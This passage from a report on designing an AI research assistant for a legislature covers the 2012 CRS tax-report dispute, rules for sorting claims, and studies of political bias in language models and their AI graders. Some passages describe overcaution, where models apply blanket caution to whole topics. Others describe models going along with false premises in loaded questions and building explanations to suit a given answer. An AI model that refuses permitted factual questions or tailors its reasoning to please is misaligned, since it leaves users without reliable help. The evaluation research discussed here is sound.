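Some of the objections to the method were good. In the Joint Economic Committee's *NEW ANALYSIS* (2012), Republican staff complained that Hungerford had ignored the total tax burden. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes, made a better objection in *CRS* (2012). It observed that the study had found no association between economic growth and any of its variables, including education, population growth and government spending. This is true of Hungerford's regression for GDP per person. A method that cannot detect an effect of education may miss an effect of taxes too.

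Hungerford's estimate in the report implies that a cut of ten percentage points in the top income tax rate was associated with growth about one point lower that year. But the standard error is so large that the 95% confidence interval runs from about three points lower to one point higher. An extra point of growth would be a major success for a tax cut, and the data could not rule it out. The regression's failure to find a relationship therefore does not show that none exists.

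William McBride of the Tax Foundation made a weaker objection. He argued that the top statutory rate (the rate written in the law) is a poor measure of taxation, because in 1958 only 236 of 45.6 million taxpayers paid a rate of 81% or more. He may be right, but if so few people paid those rates, their effect on the whole economy was probably small, which is close to what Hungerford had concluded.

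CRS reissued the report, dated December 12, with the same regression figures and finding. It added a section on methods and a warning that correlation does not show causation. Hungerford also reported extra checks, which tested for effects three and five years later, for a change in the relationship after 1980, and for the influence of monetary policy. None changed the result. These additions were worthwhile, and CRS would not have made them so soon without the complaints.

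Both sides said they were more or less satisfied. In Roll Call's *Both Sides Claim Victory in CRS Revision of Tax Report*, Hatch's spokeswoman congratulated CRS for listening. Chris Van Hollen, a senior House Democrat, said CRS had "put a stake in the heart" of the Republican argument, but the regressions had not disproved it. Roll Call's reporter, Emma Dumain, told WNYC Studios that the fight over the report had overshadowed its findings.

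CRS still faced accusations of partisanship after the withdrawal, but now they came from Democrats. In the Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *Levin Requests Explanation on Pulled CRS Report* (2012), Sander Levin accused CRS of giving in to political pressure. The report was missing from Congress's internal site for eleven weeks, including election day, although anyone could read a copy on the New York Times website. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Some Comments on the “Withdrawal” of a CRS Report*, Steven Aftergood suggested the simpler course of answering the critics, revising the report where they were right and explaining where they were wrong. CRS could have done all of this with the report still up.

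### What the edits changed

CRS also changed many of the report's words. In Government Executive's *CRS Works on Its Word Choice*, the CRS spokeswoman described word choice, "appropriately qualified assertions", documentation and balanced tone as aspects of objectivity. That description covers very different kinds of edits. Some made the report more accurate or less irritating to read, while others only made it harder to attack.

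| September version | December version | What the edit improved |
|---|---|---|
| "Bush tax cuts" | "Bush-era tax cuts" | Only safety. Both names mean the same laws. |
| "There is not conclusive evidence" | "This analysis finds no conclusive evidence" | Accuracy. The claim now covers one study, not all research. |
| "steady reduction in the top tax rates" | "reduction in the top statutory tax rates" | Accuracy. The top rate rose in the 1990s, and few people paid it in full. |
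| tax rates on "the rich" | tax rates on "high-income taxpayers" | Tone and accuracy. The data measure income, not wealth. |
| raising the rate on "millionaires" | raising the rate on "high-income taxpayers" | Tone, with some loss of accuracy. The proposal concerned incomes above $1 million. |
| "attempts to clarify" | "attempts to explore" | Only safety. |
| "Proponents of higher tax rates" | "Skeptics of this view" | Nothing. It describes one side only as doubters of the other. |
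| "substantial evidence" that taxes have little effect on how much people work | "Some of the evidence" | Mostly safety. The reader no longer learns how much evidence there is. |

(Roll Call gave the second of the original phrases as "there is no conclusive evidence", which is a little stronger than what Hungerford wrote.)

The change to "this analysis finds" is the most useful one for an assistant to copy. Both versions sound cautious, but the December wording limits the claim to Hungerford's data, which covered 66 years in one country, while the September wording covered all findings on top tax rates and growth.

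The phrase "some of the evidence" is less careful than it looks, because it would be true whether nine studies in ten agreed or only one did. In the footnote, Hungerford explained that the larger estimates often come from a particular type of economic model and depend on its assumptions. Including that explanation in the sentence would have told readers about the disagreement and how to weigh it. Language models easily produce vague hedges like this, so designers need a way to tell good qualifications from bad ones. A good qualification gives the reader information about the evidence, such as which years it covers or how large the uncertainty is. The assistant should delete any qualification whose only effect is to prevent the sentence from being quoted against its author.

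Loaded words are a separate problem because they contain judgements that the writer hasn't argued for. Some readers, for example, may hear an accusation in "the rich". A milder synonym is often the wrong fix because it can lose information. "High-income taxpayers" was less exact than it needed to be for a proposal about incomes above $1 million. A number or a date usually works better. "The 2001 and 2003 tax cuts" identifies the laws without mentioning a president, and "households with incomes over $1 million" is more polite and more exact than "millionaires".

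CRS also added an economist's argument that others had exaggerated the rise in inequality, which readers needed to judge the finding on incomes. It dropped a passage on two political scientists who argue that officials had rewritten economic rules to benefit the few. CRS does not explain why in the reissued report.

### Sorting the claims

A workable rule is for the assistant to break a question into separate claims and classify each as settled fact, contested evidence or value judgement.

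The assistant should state settled facts plainly and cite its sources. A fact is settled if an informed opponent would have to concede it after checking the source, which could be the text of a law, an official statistic or many independent studies that reached the same result. If the top rate is 35%, the assistant should not write "Democrats say that the top rate is 35%." If a staffer's question assumes something false, the assistant should correct the assumption before answering.

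Evidence is contested when a question has a factual answer but competent researchers disagree about it or the data are too weak to settle it. Most predictions about a bill's effects fall into this category, as do many legal opinions. The assistant should reach a conclusion on these questions, reporting which way the evidence leans and how strongly, what the studies measured, and why they differ. CRS's neutrality did the most damage here, because a list of opposing studies leaves a busy staffer with the job of weighing them, which needed an expert.

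A value judgement is a claim that people would still dispute if they agreed on all the facts. The assistant should stay neutral on these claims. It should describe the main positions in words their supporters would accept, but not choose between them. It has no special expertise in how to weigh growth against equality, for example, and nobody elected it to decide.

A single sentence often contains more than one kind of claim, and the assistant should treat each separately. For example, "tax rates on the rich are too low because they pay a smaller share of their income than their secretaries" combines a factual claim about shares with a judgement about fairness. True facts can also imply a contested claim. Hungerford noted in his summary that the economy grew by 4.2% a year in the 1950s, when the top tax rate was typically above 90%, and by 1.7% a year in the 2000s, when it was 35%. Both figures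 are settled, but side by side they suggest that high taxes cause growth, which Hungerford did not believe the data showed. When facts together suggest a conclusion, the assistant should treat that conclusion as a claim too.

### The rule applied to the tax question

Suppose a staffer had asked an assistant in December 2012, "Will letting the top tax rate go back up hurt the economy, and should my boss vote for it?"

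The assistant would start with the settled facts. The top rate was 35%, down from 39.6% in the 1990s. Official projections put the extra revenue from returning the top rates to their earlier levels at $49 billion in 2013, about 0.3% of GDP. The revenue figure was a forecast, but it is a settled fact that this was the official forecast.

Researchers disagree about how taxes affect growth. Hungerford found no clear relationship, with a wide margin of error. The Tax Foundation counted 26 studies of taxes and growth, only three of which found no effect. It also cited one estimate that cutting the average marginal rate by one percentage point raises the next year's GDP per person by about 0.5%. The left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities disputed that count in *What Really Is the Evidence on Taxes and Growth?* and argued that the Tax Foundation had misrepresented several of the studies.

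An assistant following CRS's neutral model would stop there, having reported that two think tanks disagree. But the two sides are partly answering different questions. Most of the Tax Foundation's studies concerned taxes on everyone or on companies, and McBride admitted he knew of no published study that focused on the top rates paid by high earners. Hungerford's revised version cited a then-unpublished paper by Owen Zidar, who found that tax changes for high earners had a negligible relationship with growth, much weaker than that of equal-sized changes for the bottom 90%. The assistant could therefore conclude that "several studies find that broad income tax cuts raise growth. There is much less research on cuts limited to the highest earners. It finds little or no effect, but is too imprecise to rule one out." That answer somewhat favours the Democrats' position, and it would have been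 fair in 2012. An assistant answering now would have to include fourteen years of later research, and might reach a different conclusion.

The assistant would explain, without recommending a vote, that the decision depends on how the member weighs a possible small loss of growth against lower borrowing and a more equal distribution of income, and on whether the member thinks high earners already pay a fair share.

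This answer would not have prevented the complaints, but they would have had to be about the evidence, and CRS could have answered them. Hatch's office would still have disliked the conclusion, and Van Hollen claimed too much even after CRS had qualified its wording.

### Is sorting claims itself political?

Deciding that a claim is settled means no longer presenting both sides as equals. Richard Grimmett, a former CRS analyst, said in a 2013 court filing that there is "no fully neutral, totally non-controversial way" to address a contested policy issue. In his experience, when offices complained, it was nearly always because a report had not supported their view. An assistant that decided which claims were settled would get the same complaints from far more people.

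The objection is correct, but it also applies to neutrality. Writing "some say" about every claim is also a way of sorting claims, because it gives GAO's mistaken $70 billion figure the same standing as the correction. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) makes a similar point, arguing that designers should give up on true neutrality and choose among eight ways of approximating it, each with its own drawbacks.

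An assistant could be neutral in several senses. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. An institution is neutral in aim if it isn't trying to favour anyone, and neutral in effect if nobody gains. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, and the tax report illustrates this. Publishing it helped the Democrats and withdrawing it helped the Republicans, so CRS had no option that helped nobody. But it could have applied the same standard of evidence whichever party the result helped.

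An assistant can go further than an analyst usually does by showing how it sorts claims. It can label the effect on growth as contested, give the reason in a sentence, and name the kind of finding that would change the label. A Republican staffer who thinks the label is wrong then has something specific to challenge. Some labels will still anger one party, and at times one party will have more of its favourite claims contradicted than the other. An assistant that adjusted its labels to contradict both parties equally would be doing what CRS did with "some of the evidence". A tester can measure whether a model applies one standard to both parties.

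### When the model is wrongly sure

The second, more practical objection is that a language model may call a claim settled because the claim appeared often in its training text or because the staffer seemed to expect that answer, whereas an analyst has usually read the literature first.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models to answer questions with a yes or no and a short explanation. Between 0 and 11% of responses were balanced, and most conditions produced no balanced responses. This isn't very damning, since the prompt asked for a yes or a no. The explanations are more worrying, because models built them to suit the answer they had given, drawing on different knowledge for a "yes" than for a "no", even where the answer contradicted established facts. A model's persuasive explanation is therefore poor evidence that it has sorted a claim correctly.

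The two exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights, where models tended to avoid a direct answer. The study suggests that developers may have hard-coded this. If so, they applied caution to whole topics, which is too broad. People disagree about whether abortion should be legal, but the number of abortions in a given year is a matter of record, and an assistant that becomes cautious whenever abortion is mentioned will fail a staffer who needs that number.

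A staffer's wording can also mislead a model. A staffer who asks "How much did the Bush tax cuts boost growth?" assumes that they did, while one who asks "Why did tax cuts for the rich fail?" assumes the reverse. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on loaded political questions and found that they often went along with false assumptions. The models also challenged claims about parties at both ends of the political spectrum more often than claims about other parties, although their knowledge of all the parties was about equal. These models are now more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but a legislature would be unwise to assume so without testing.

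An assistant should call a claim settled only if it has found outside sources that establish it, preferably including ones that usually disagree, rather than rely on the model's confidence. Hungerford and the Tax Foundation disagreed about almost everything in the tax report, but both gave 91% as the top rate in the late 1950s. The assistant should also need evidence before it calls a claim contested. A rival study with different data might be enough to make an official statistic contested, but a press release denying it is not. For questions that come up often, a research service's analysts could decide which claims are settled and date each decision, so that the model would not have to judge them again for every request.

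When the assistant finds no good sources, it should tell the staffer that it found no good evidence either way and where it looked, so the staffer can decide whether to call an analyst. It should not call the question "contested" by default. That would be another way of saying "some say this, some say that," and it would often be false, because experts may agree on the answer even if the search missed it.

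## Can a language model be even-handed, and how would anyone know?

The best current models give nearly equal help to opposing political requests, at least in English and on American politics. But the companies that sell the models ran two of the best-known tests, and they used AI models to grade the answers without checking them against a key of correct facts. Researchers who tested other languages, or asked people on both sides to rate the answers, found imbalances that the companies' scores don't show.

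### How slant gets in

A model can pick up a political slant at several stages, starting with its training text, from which it learns the words people use about politicians and policies. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites earlier research that found Wikipedia somewhat more negative in tone about public figures on the right than about others. A model trained on those articles may learn that association along with the facts.

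Providers then pay people to compare answers, and adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. If most raters find one side's phrasing more reasonable, the model shifts towards that side, even though nobody has given it instructions about politics. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Faulborn and colleagues that models tuned to follow instructions generally lean further left. This tuning involves more than ratings, so it isn't clear how much the raters contribute.

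The provider also gives the model explicit instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation, with instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. In training, Anthropic also rewards answers that fit written character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. These instructions can change as the politics around them change. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality just as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". A legislature's assistant also may not use Anthropic's system prompt, which applies in the company's own app. A customer that builds an assistant on the underlying model writes its own instructions and can make them as partisan as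 it likes, within Anthropic's usage policy.

Retrieved documents can introduce a slant that the model itself doesn't have. Vlahos and colleagues compared articles on 1,394 members of governments in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Four AI judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. Grokipedia's articles were particularly flattering to politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia's were flattering to social liberals. An assistant briefing a member on a visiting finance minister could therefore describe the minister differently depending on which encyclopedia its search found first.

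Finally, there is the request, both its wording and its language. The effect of language turns out to be surprisingly large.

### Why political quizzes say little

The oldest way to measure slant is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people, such as the Political Compass, which plots respondents on a chart according to whether they agree with a series of statements. Researchers have often found that models score left of centre.

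Scores on political opinion tests are weak evidence of how a model will handle legislative work. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has argued that either the zero point of such a test or the average of public opinion is neutral. Most of the tests are also multiple choice, and models often behave differently when they write freely. A model that ticks "agree" beside "the rich should pay more tax" might still summarise a tax bill well for a staffer. Another model could decline every question, be scored as a centrist, and still leave the best conservative objection out of every summary.

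### The same request from both sides

A better test is to give the model two requests that differ only in political side and compare the answers. For example, one request might ask for an essay on why the Democrats' health policy is better, and the other for an essay on why the Republicans' policy is better.

Anthropic published an automated version of this test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts cover nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, evaluating evidence and funny stories. A Claude model grades each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other fails this measure. The grader separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

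Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The top four are too close to rank. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released that September, has newer results. Without a system prompt, the model scored 98.3%, against 94.9% for its predecessor, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user, neither of which is a large part of a legislative aide's work.

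A model can also have a high average score and still fail badly on particular topics. If 98.3% of pairs passed, about 23 failed, and with nine pairs per topic, those could include every pair on two topics. When Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's grading instructions to 11 models, 14.5% of the pairs were lopsided overall, but the share was between 25% and 40% on gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models did worse on those three topics and gave more help to the side arguing in favour. In this study, "in favour" means supporting, say, environmental policies, which isn't always the left-wing position. The models were mostly smaller and cheaper than the ones Anthropic tested, and they worked in 16 languages, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

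OpenAI took a different approach. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, which run from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On the US border, for example, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one of an invasion. The grader, GPT-5, scores each answer on its own from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looks for five faults:

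- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with the most bias on charged liberal questions. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models, the worst of which had scored 0.138. These numbers are hard to interpret because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, which would mean no bias.

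OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. As OpenAI acknowledges, this low rate partly reflects how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean bias in a tenth of the political responses. In a legislature, most questions are political. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so its results don't cover an assistant that retrieves documents.

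### Who grades the grader?

All of these scores depend on an AI judge, and the judges disagree. In the encyclopedia study, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% of the same articles neutral using the same definition. Yet all four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. So a judge may be unreliable at measuring how biased a text is and still be fairly good at identifying which of two sources is more biased.

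Some of the disagreement between graders is about what counts as help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was only a statement that the issue was complex and people had different views. Claude, as a grader, failed such pairs. Claude's standard seems better for legislative work, since an aide who asks for the case against a bill and gets a paragraph about complexity still doesn't have the arguments they asked for.

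A model acting as a judge may also favour its own answers. Amayuelas and colleagues found that a model from the Canadian company Cohere rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than two other judges did. The Google and OpenAI judges showed no such bias. Human graders are not fully reliable either. In Anthropic's checks, they agreed on 85% of pairs, compared with 92% for two AI graders.

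### Asking people on both sides

The most direct way to find out whether both sides consider an answer fair is to ask them. In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. But a refusal to answer also favours neither party, even though it helps nobody. Stray and colleagues therefore proposed a more demanding definition, under which both sides approve of a neutral answer as much as possible and about equally.

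They recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They chose 20 issues on which values divide the public, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, that ranged from neutral to strongly slanted. Five models answered all 200 questions with minimal instructions. GPT 5.4 also wrote three other answers to each question: one from each side's perspective, and a "balanced" one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the tradeoffs.

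Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). A score of 0.75 therefore means "agree", not that 75% of people approved.

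The scoring rule first discards any answer if another gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The rule then selects the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. Without the first step, an answer that everybody hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral |
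|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's pleased both groups almost equally on average, but it reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, because some other answer nearly always pleased people more. It also pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, and these gaps offset each other in the average.

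The most useful finding for anyone designing an assistant is that the same GPT model produced both the most lopsided default answers and the most neutral balanced ones (see the two GPT rows). The difference was a short set of instructions. Each side's approval was only 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for one written from its own perspective. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

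Abortion was a harder topic, since conservatives' approval of an answer fell by 26% when it included the other side. Some participants objected to balance in principle, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Answers to charged questions also scored lower, which is consistent with OpenAI's result.

The participants were members of the public reading short answers about values, and a committee aide checking a bill summary may want something quite different. But the study grouped people by their position on each issue rather than by party, which would suit a legislature well. It found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty hardly followed the usual left-right line. Members of a legislature cross party lines too, so a panel judging an answer about a farm bill should probably include both supporters and opponents of the bill, whatever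 their party.

### How a wrong answer can win

Approval is not accuracy, and the scoring rule can prefer a false answer to a true one. Take the item veto again, where Fisher cut GAO's estimate of the savings from $70 billion to $2–3 billion at most. Suppose that supporters and opponents of the veto had rated three answers, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
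| "It would have saved up to $70 billion." | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| "It would have saved about $35 billion." | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| "It would have saved $2–3 billion at most." | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Both sides never agree that one answer is better than another, so all three are on the frontier, and the rule picks $35 billion. That figure is more than ten times too high and rests on no analysis. The accurate answer comes last because it disappoints the supporters. A paired test can fail in a similar way. If a grader wants equally strong evidence on both sides, a model that defends $70 billion as skillfully as $3 billion gets full marks.

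Stray and colleagues anticipate this objection. They limited their study to questions of value, and they expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards the truth. They leave this expectation for future research to test. It seems plausible when the raters know the subject, but an aide who has never seen the data can't tell that $35 billion, which sounds like a sensible compromise, is wrong.

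The remedy is to check the facts first and use approval only to choose among the accurate answers. In the example, this rules out the first two answers. An editor can then improve the third, perhaps by explaining where GAO's estimate went wrong and adding that some people want the veto for reasons other than savings. That might raise the supporters' score from 0.40 to 0.55 without changing the number in the answer. Approval is a good guide to wording and to which arguments people feel are missing, but it should not influence the figures.

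### The language of the request

Nearly all of this evidence is about English. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models that were in use in early 2026, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. They asked each model for ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral on every topic in every language, about 74,000 passages in all. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and trained a simple classifier to distinguish that model's arguments in favour from its arguments against. They then used the classifier to see which side the neutral passages were closer to. Because this method compares a model's neutral passages with its own arguments in the same language, the researchers did not have to decide where the political centre lies in Thailand or Brazil.

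Results for the neutral passages varied with the language. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. The pattern was similar across models from five countries, so changing providers would not remove it.

There is also no simple correction, because no language produces answers that lean consistently one way. Portuguese and Chinese answers were far apart on public transport, but on other topics the gap narrowed or reversed. Language made the most difference on democracy and gender and the least on renewable energy.

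These percentages describe only the systematic variation, which was 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, each from a different prompt. The paper attributes this 88% to the prompts, but its own upper bound puts their share at less than half, and some of the rest is probably noise. Whatever the cause, a single answer reveals almost nothing about where a model stands.

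Translation is the other weak point. The researchers had another model translate the prompts only once, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of the particular words chosen. To estimate the effect of wording, they swapped synonyms within a language. That moved the neutral passages by 0.163 on their scale, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. So wording may explain part of the language effect but probably not all of it.

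OpenAI reported in 2025 that the main forms of bias in its models seemed consistent across regions. That is compatible with these results, since a model can show the same kinds of bias everywhere and still lean different ways in different languages.

In a parliament with several working languages, two members of the same committee could ask the same question and get differently slanted answers without knowing it. The European Parliament has 24 official languages, of which the study covered six. A parliament could have the assistant research and write each answer in one language, then translate the finished text. Every member would get the same answer and reviewers would need to check only one original, but any slant from that language would reach everyone. If members prefer to work directly in their own languages, the parliament has to test each language on each topic, because averaging across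 topics would cancel out the differences it is looking for.

### Is neutrality impossible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* gives two kinds of reason for the claim in its title. People disagree about what "neutral" means, so no answer can satisfy every definition, and the training data, the algorithms and users' own behaviour all introduce bias that nobody can remove completely. But the paper adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and it describes eight ways to approximate it. These work at the level of a single response, all the responses of one system, or all the AI models in use.

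These levels can conflict. If each party in a legislature used its own slanted assistant, the assistants might be neutral on average, but the parties would no longer work from shared facts. A shared research service should therefore care most about the second level, where one system treats every office alike, and it can measure this with paired tests.

The best reply to the impossibility argument starts from the purpose of neutrality. Drawing on research into mediation, Stray and colleagues argue that this purpose is to keep the trust of both sides. A mediator can have opinions as long as both parties accept how the mediator behaves, and anyone can check that by asking the parties. Stray and colleagues also argue that an AI that never influenced anyone's politics would be bad, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a reader's mind.

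This reply works, but it shifts the subject slightly. It shows that an assistant can earn trust from both sides, but the item-veto example shows that such trust may be undeserved. The impossibility argument is right that no provider can honestly certify a model as neutral. But a buyer can ignore that label and require specific results that can be achieved and measured, such as equal error rates for both parties' offices.

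### A test before buying

A legislature could run such a test in a few weeks with its own research staff. The sizes below are a suggestion.

1. Analysts write 60 questions modelled on real requests, with identifying details removed, on 12 topics. For every factual part they prepare an answer key, with sources, before anyone sees the assistant's output. The topics should include gender, immigration and climate change, where models have done worst.

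2. They write each question in five versions, from charged on one side through neutral to charged on the other, as OpenAI did. They then submit every version three times: with no party named, as a Republican office and as a Democratic one (or the local equivalents). That makes 900 answers per language.

3. They test the whole assistant, with its real instructions and document collection, and save the documents it retrieved. If an answer is slanted, they can then see whether the slant was already in the sources.

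4. Analysts who can't see the version or the party label check the facts against the key. Two AI graders from different companies, neither of them the assistant's provider, then compare the paired answers for depth and missing arguments. People regrade a sample of at least 100 pairs, including all those on which the graders disagree.

5. For questions of value, a panel of staff who support and oppose each policy rates the answers that passed the fact check. A reasonable minimum is 0.60 from both sides, since Stray and colleagues found an answer that good on all 20 of their issues.

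The legislature should set the passing marks, both overall and for each topic, before it sees any results. It should also know how small a gap the test can detect. With 300 answers per party label, error rates of 5% for one party and 9% for the other would be barely distinguishable from chance even if all the answers were independent, and answers to the same question are not. Adding new questions helps more than rewording the old ones. Each topic has only 25 answers per party, so a bad result on one topic is a reason to write another 20 questions on it before drawing conclusions.

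The service should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model or anyone changes the instructions or the document collection. It should keep half of the questions secret so that no provider can train a model to pass them. The contract should require the provider to give notice of each update and keep the old version running until the new one has passed. If the new version fails only on immigration, the service can first try better instructions, which takes little effort and closed most of GPT's gap. Meanwhile, it can send immigration questions to an analyst until the model passes a retest.

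## How should the assistant set out policy options?

Once staffers know what the evidence shows, they usually ask what Congress could do about the problem. Research services mostly respond by listing policy options and their likely effects, and leave the choice to the member. An assistant should do the same by default, but if a member has stated a goal and the evidence clearly favours one way of reaching it, the assistant should name that option. Both approaches depend on good analysis of each option, which the services have often done badly.

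### No law forbids recommendations

The statute that governs CRS does not ban recommendations, so the ban is CRS's own policy, which it could relax without a new law. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* contains the duties Congress gave CRS in 1970, which CRS must carry out "without partisan bias". When a committee asks, CRS must help it in "determining the advisability of enacting" a proposal, estimate the probable results of the proposal and its alternatives, and evaluate other ways of getting those results. It is hard to help a committee decide whether a bill is advisable without coming close to giving advice. But the committee makes the decision, so the wording also fits CRS's practice of setting out the case without making a recommendation. This duty covers only committees. CRS owes individual members information, research and short memos on bills, and the law does not mention advisability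 for them.

OTA's staff had a similar rule, and many of them thought it came from Congress. Five employees who finished an internal review in May 1993 found no such rule in OTA's founding statute and could not locate any written policy from its director or board (OTA, 1993). Some staff believed OTA prohibited all recommendations, while others thought it preferred well-supported ones. Former project directors were also divided. One held that no OTA report could be too even-handed, while another complained that OTA cared so much about balance that it gave little thought to being "effective as an agent of change".

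An assistant will also behave inconsistently if it has no written rule on recommendations. Its instructions should define what counts as a recommendation and specify when, if ever, it may make one.

### What OTA found in its own reports

The reviewers read 18 full reports, about three-quarters of a typical year's output. Programme managers had chosen them as examples of good policy analysis, so OTA's ordinary reports were probably worse. Four former congressional staffers separately assessed 12 reports, and 13 current staffers gave telephone interviews.

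The reviewers found problematic lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports (one-third, according to another chapter of the review). One report was so one-sided that it looked like advocacy. A few others explained how to carry out a policy without giving any reason to adopt it.

These judgements were not very reliable. The reviewers and the former staffers had ten reports in common, and each group found lapses in five of them. They agreed that two reports had lapses and two did not, but disagreed on the other six. If each group had picked five reports at random, they would have agreed on five of the ten, on average. A legislature should not rely on one reader, or one kind of reader, to decide whether a list of options is slanted.

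Seven reports also made recommendations, explicitly or implicitly. The reviewers thought three of these reports supported their recommendations well, with data and analysis that did not depend much on the decision-maker's values. The other four showed OTA's preference without giving good reasons for it, or left out reasonable alternatives. One former staffer complained that a report's options were "recommendations hidden under another name".

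The analysis of options was the weakest part of the reports. About eight listed options with little or no analysis of what they would cost, how well they would work or what side effects they might have. Only nine compared the options with each other. On a five-point scale, the reviewers gave the reports an average of 3.8 for describing the problem and 2.8 for the options. When the reviewers asked project directors how they had come up with the options, the most common answers were staff brainstorming and the director "sitting and thinking".

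There were plenty of options. Sixteen of the reports had at least six, and five had more than 20. A report on manufacturing discussed close to 50, scattered through the text, and the reviewers compared finding them to an Easter egg hunt. The congressional staff disagreed about whether they needed options at all, but almost all thought that OTA should analyse any option it listed.

A language model could easily make this worse, because it can list 50 plausible options in seconds, but analysing them still takes work. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared suggestions for Chinese social security from human researchers and two models, and found that GPT-4o's were vague and limited to a few policy instruments. Current models are probably more specific, but a specific option without an estimate of its effects has the same fault as OTA's options. An assistant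 should analyse perhaps four to six options properly, describe any others in one line each, and label those as unanalysed.

OTA's lists also leaned towards government action. Eight of the 18 reports included an option to create a new government body, and only three included one for a smaller federal role. The reviewers thought this might be reasonable for an office that advised Congress, but they warned that leaving out other solutions could look like ideological bias. The tests for political slant described earlier could miss this fault, because the paired answers match when an assistant gives Republican and Democratic offices the same incomplete list. The assistant's instructions should therefore require it to consider leaving the law alone, and at least one solution that relies on markets, states or private bodies. If no such solution is plausible, it should explain why.

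### GAO's three stages

GAO has since written down a method that deals with several of these faults. Its audits routinely make recommendations, but its technology assessments offer policy options instead. GAO addresses these options to anyone who could act on them, including industry and technical standards bodies, so solutions outside government belong in the list from the start. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) divides the work into three stages, though teams are expected to go back and forth between them.

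First, the team sets the scope by writing a policy objective that is not biased for or against any course of action and recording what it has left out. Next, it collects options from the literature and from experts, groups them, and drops those that are out of scope. It also chooses the dimensions on which to compare them, such as cost, legal implications, timing, uncertainty, effects on interested groups and unintended consequences. Finally, it analyses the options, revises the list if necessary, and presents the opportunities and drawbacks of each without producing a single overall ranking.

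The 2021 edition of GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* replaced a 2019 draft. As of January 2026, GAO had not marked the 2021 edition as superseded, and in July 2026 it still described its technology assessments as offering policy options. When GAO wrote the handbook, it had included policy options in only four assessments, so it had little experience with the method.

Writing an unbiased objective is the hardest part of setting out policy options. "Speed up the adoption of driverless lorries" is clearly biased because it assumes that lawmakers want driverless lorries. But every objective includes some goals and excludes others. The assistant can check an objective by asking whether an opponent of the bill could accept it, and whether leaving the law unchanged could conceivably meet it. If either answer is no, the objective assumes part of what lawmakers have yet to decide.

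### An option table for a real bill

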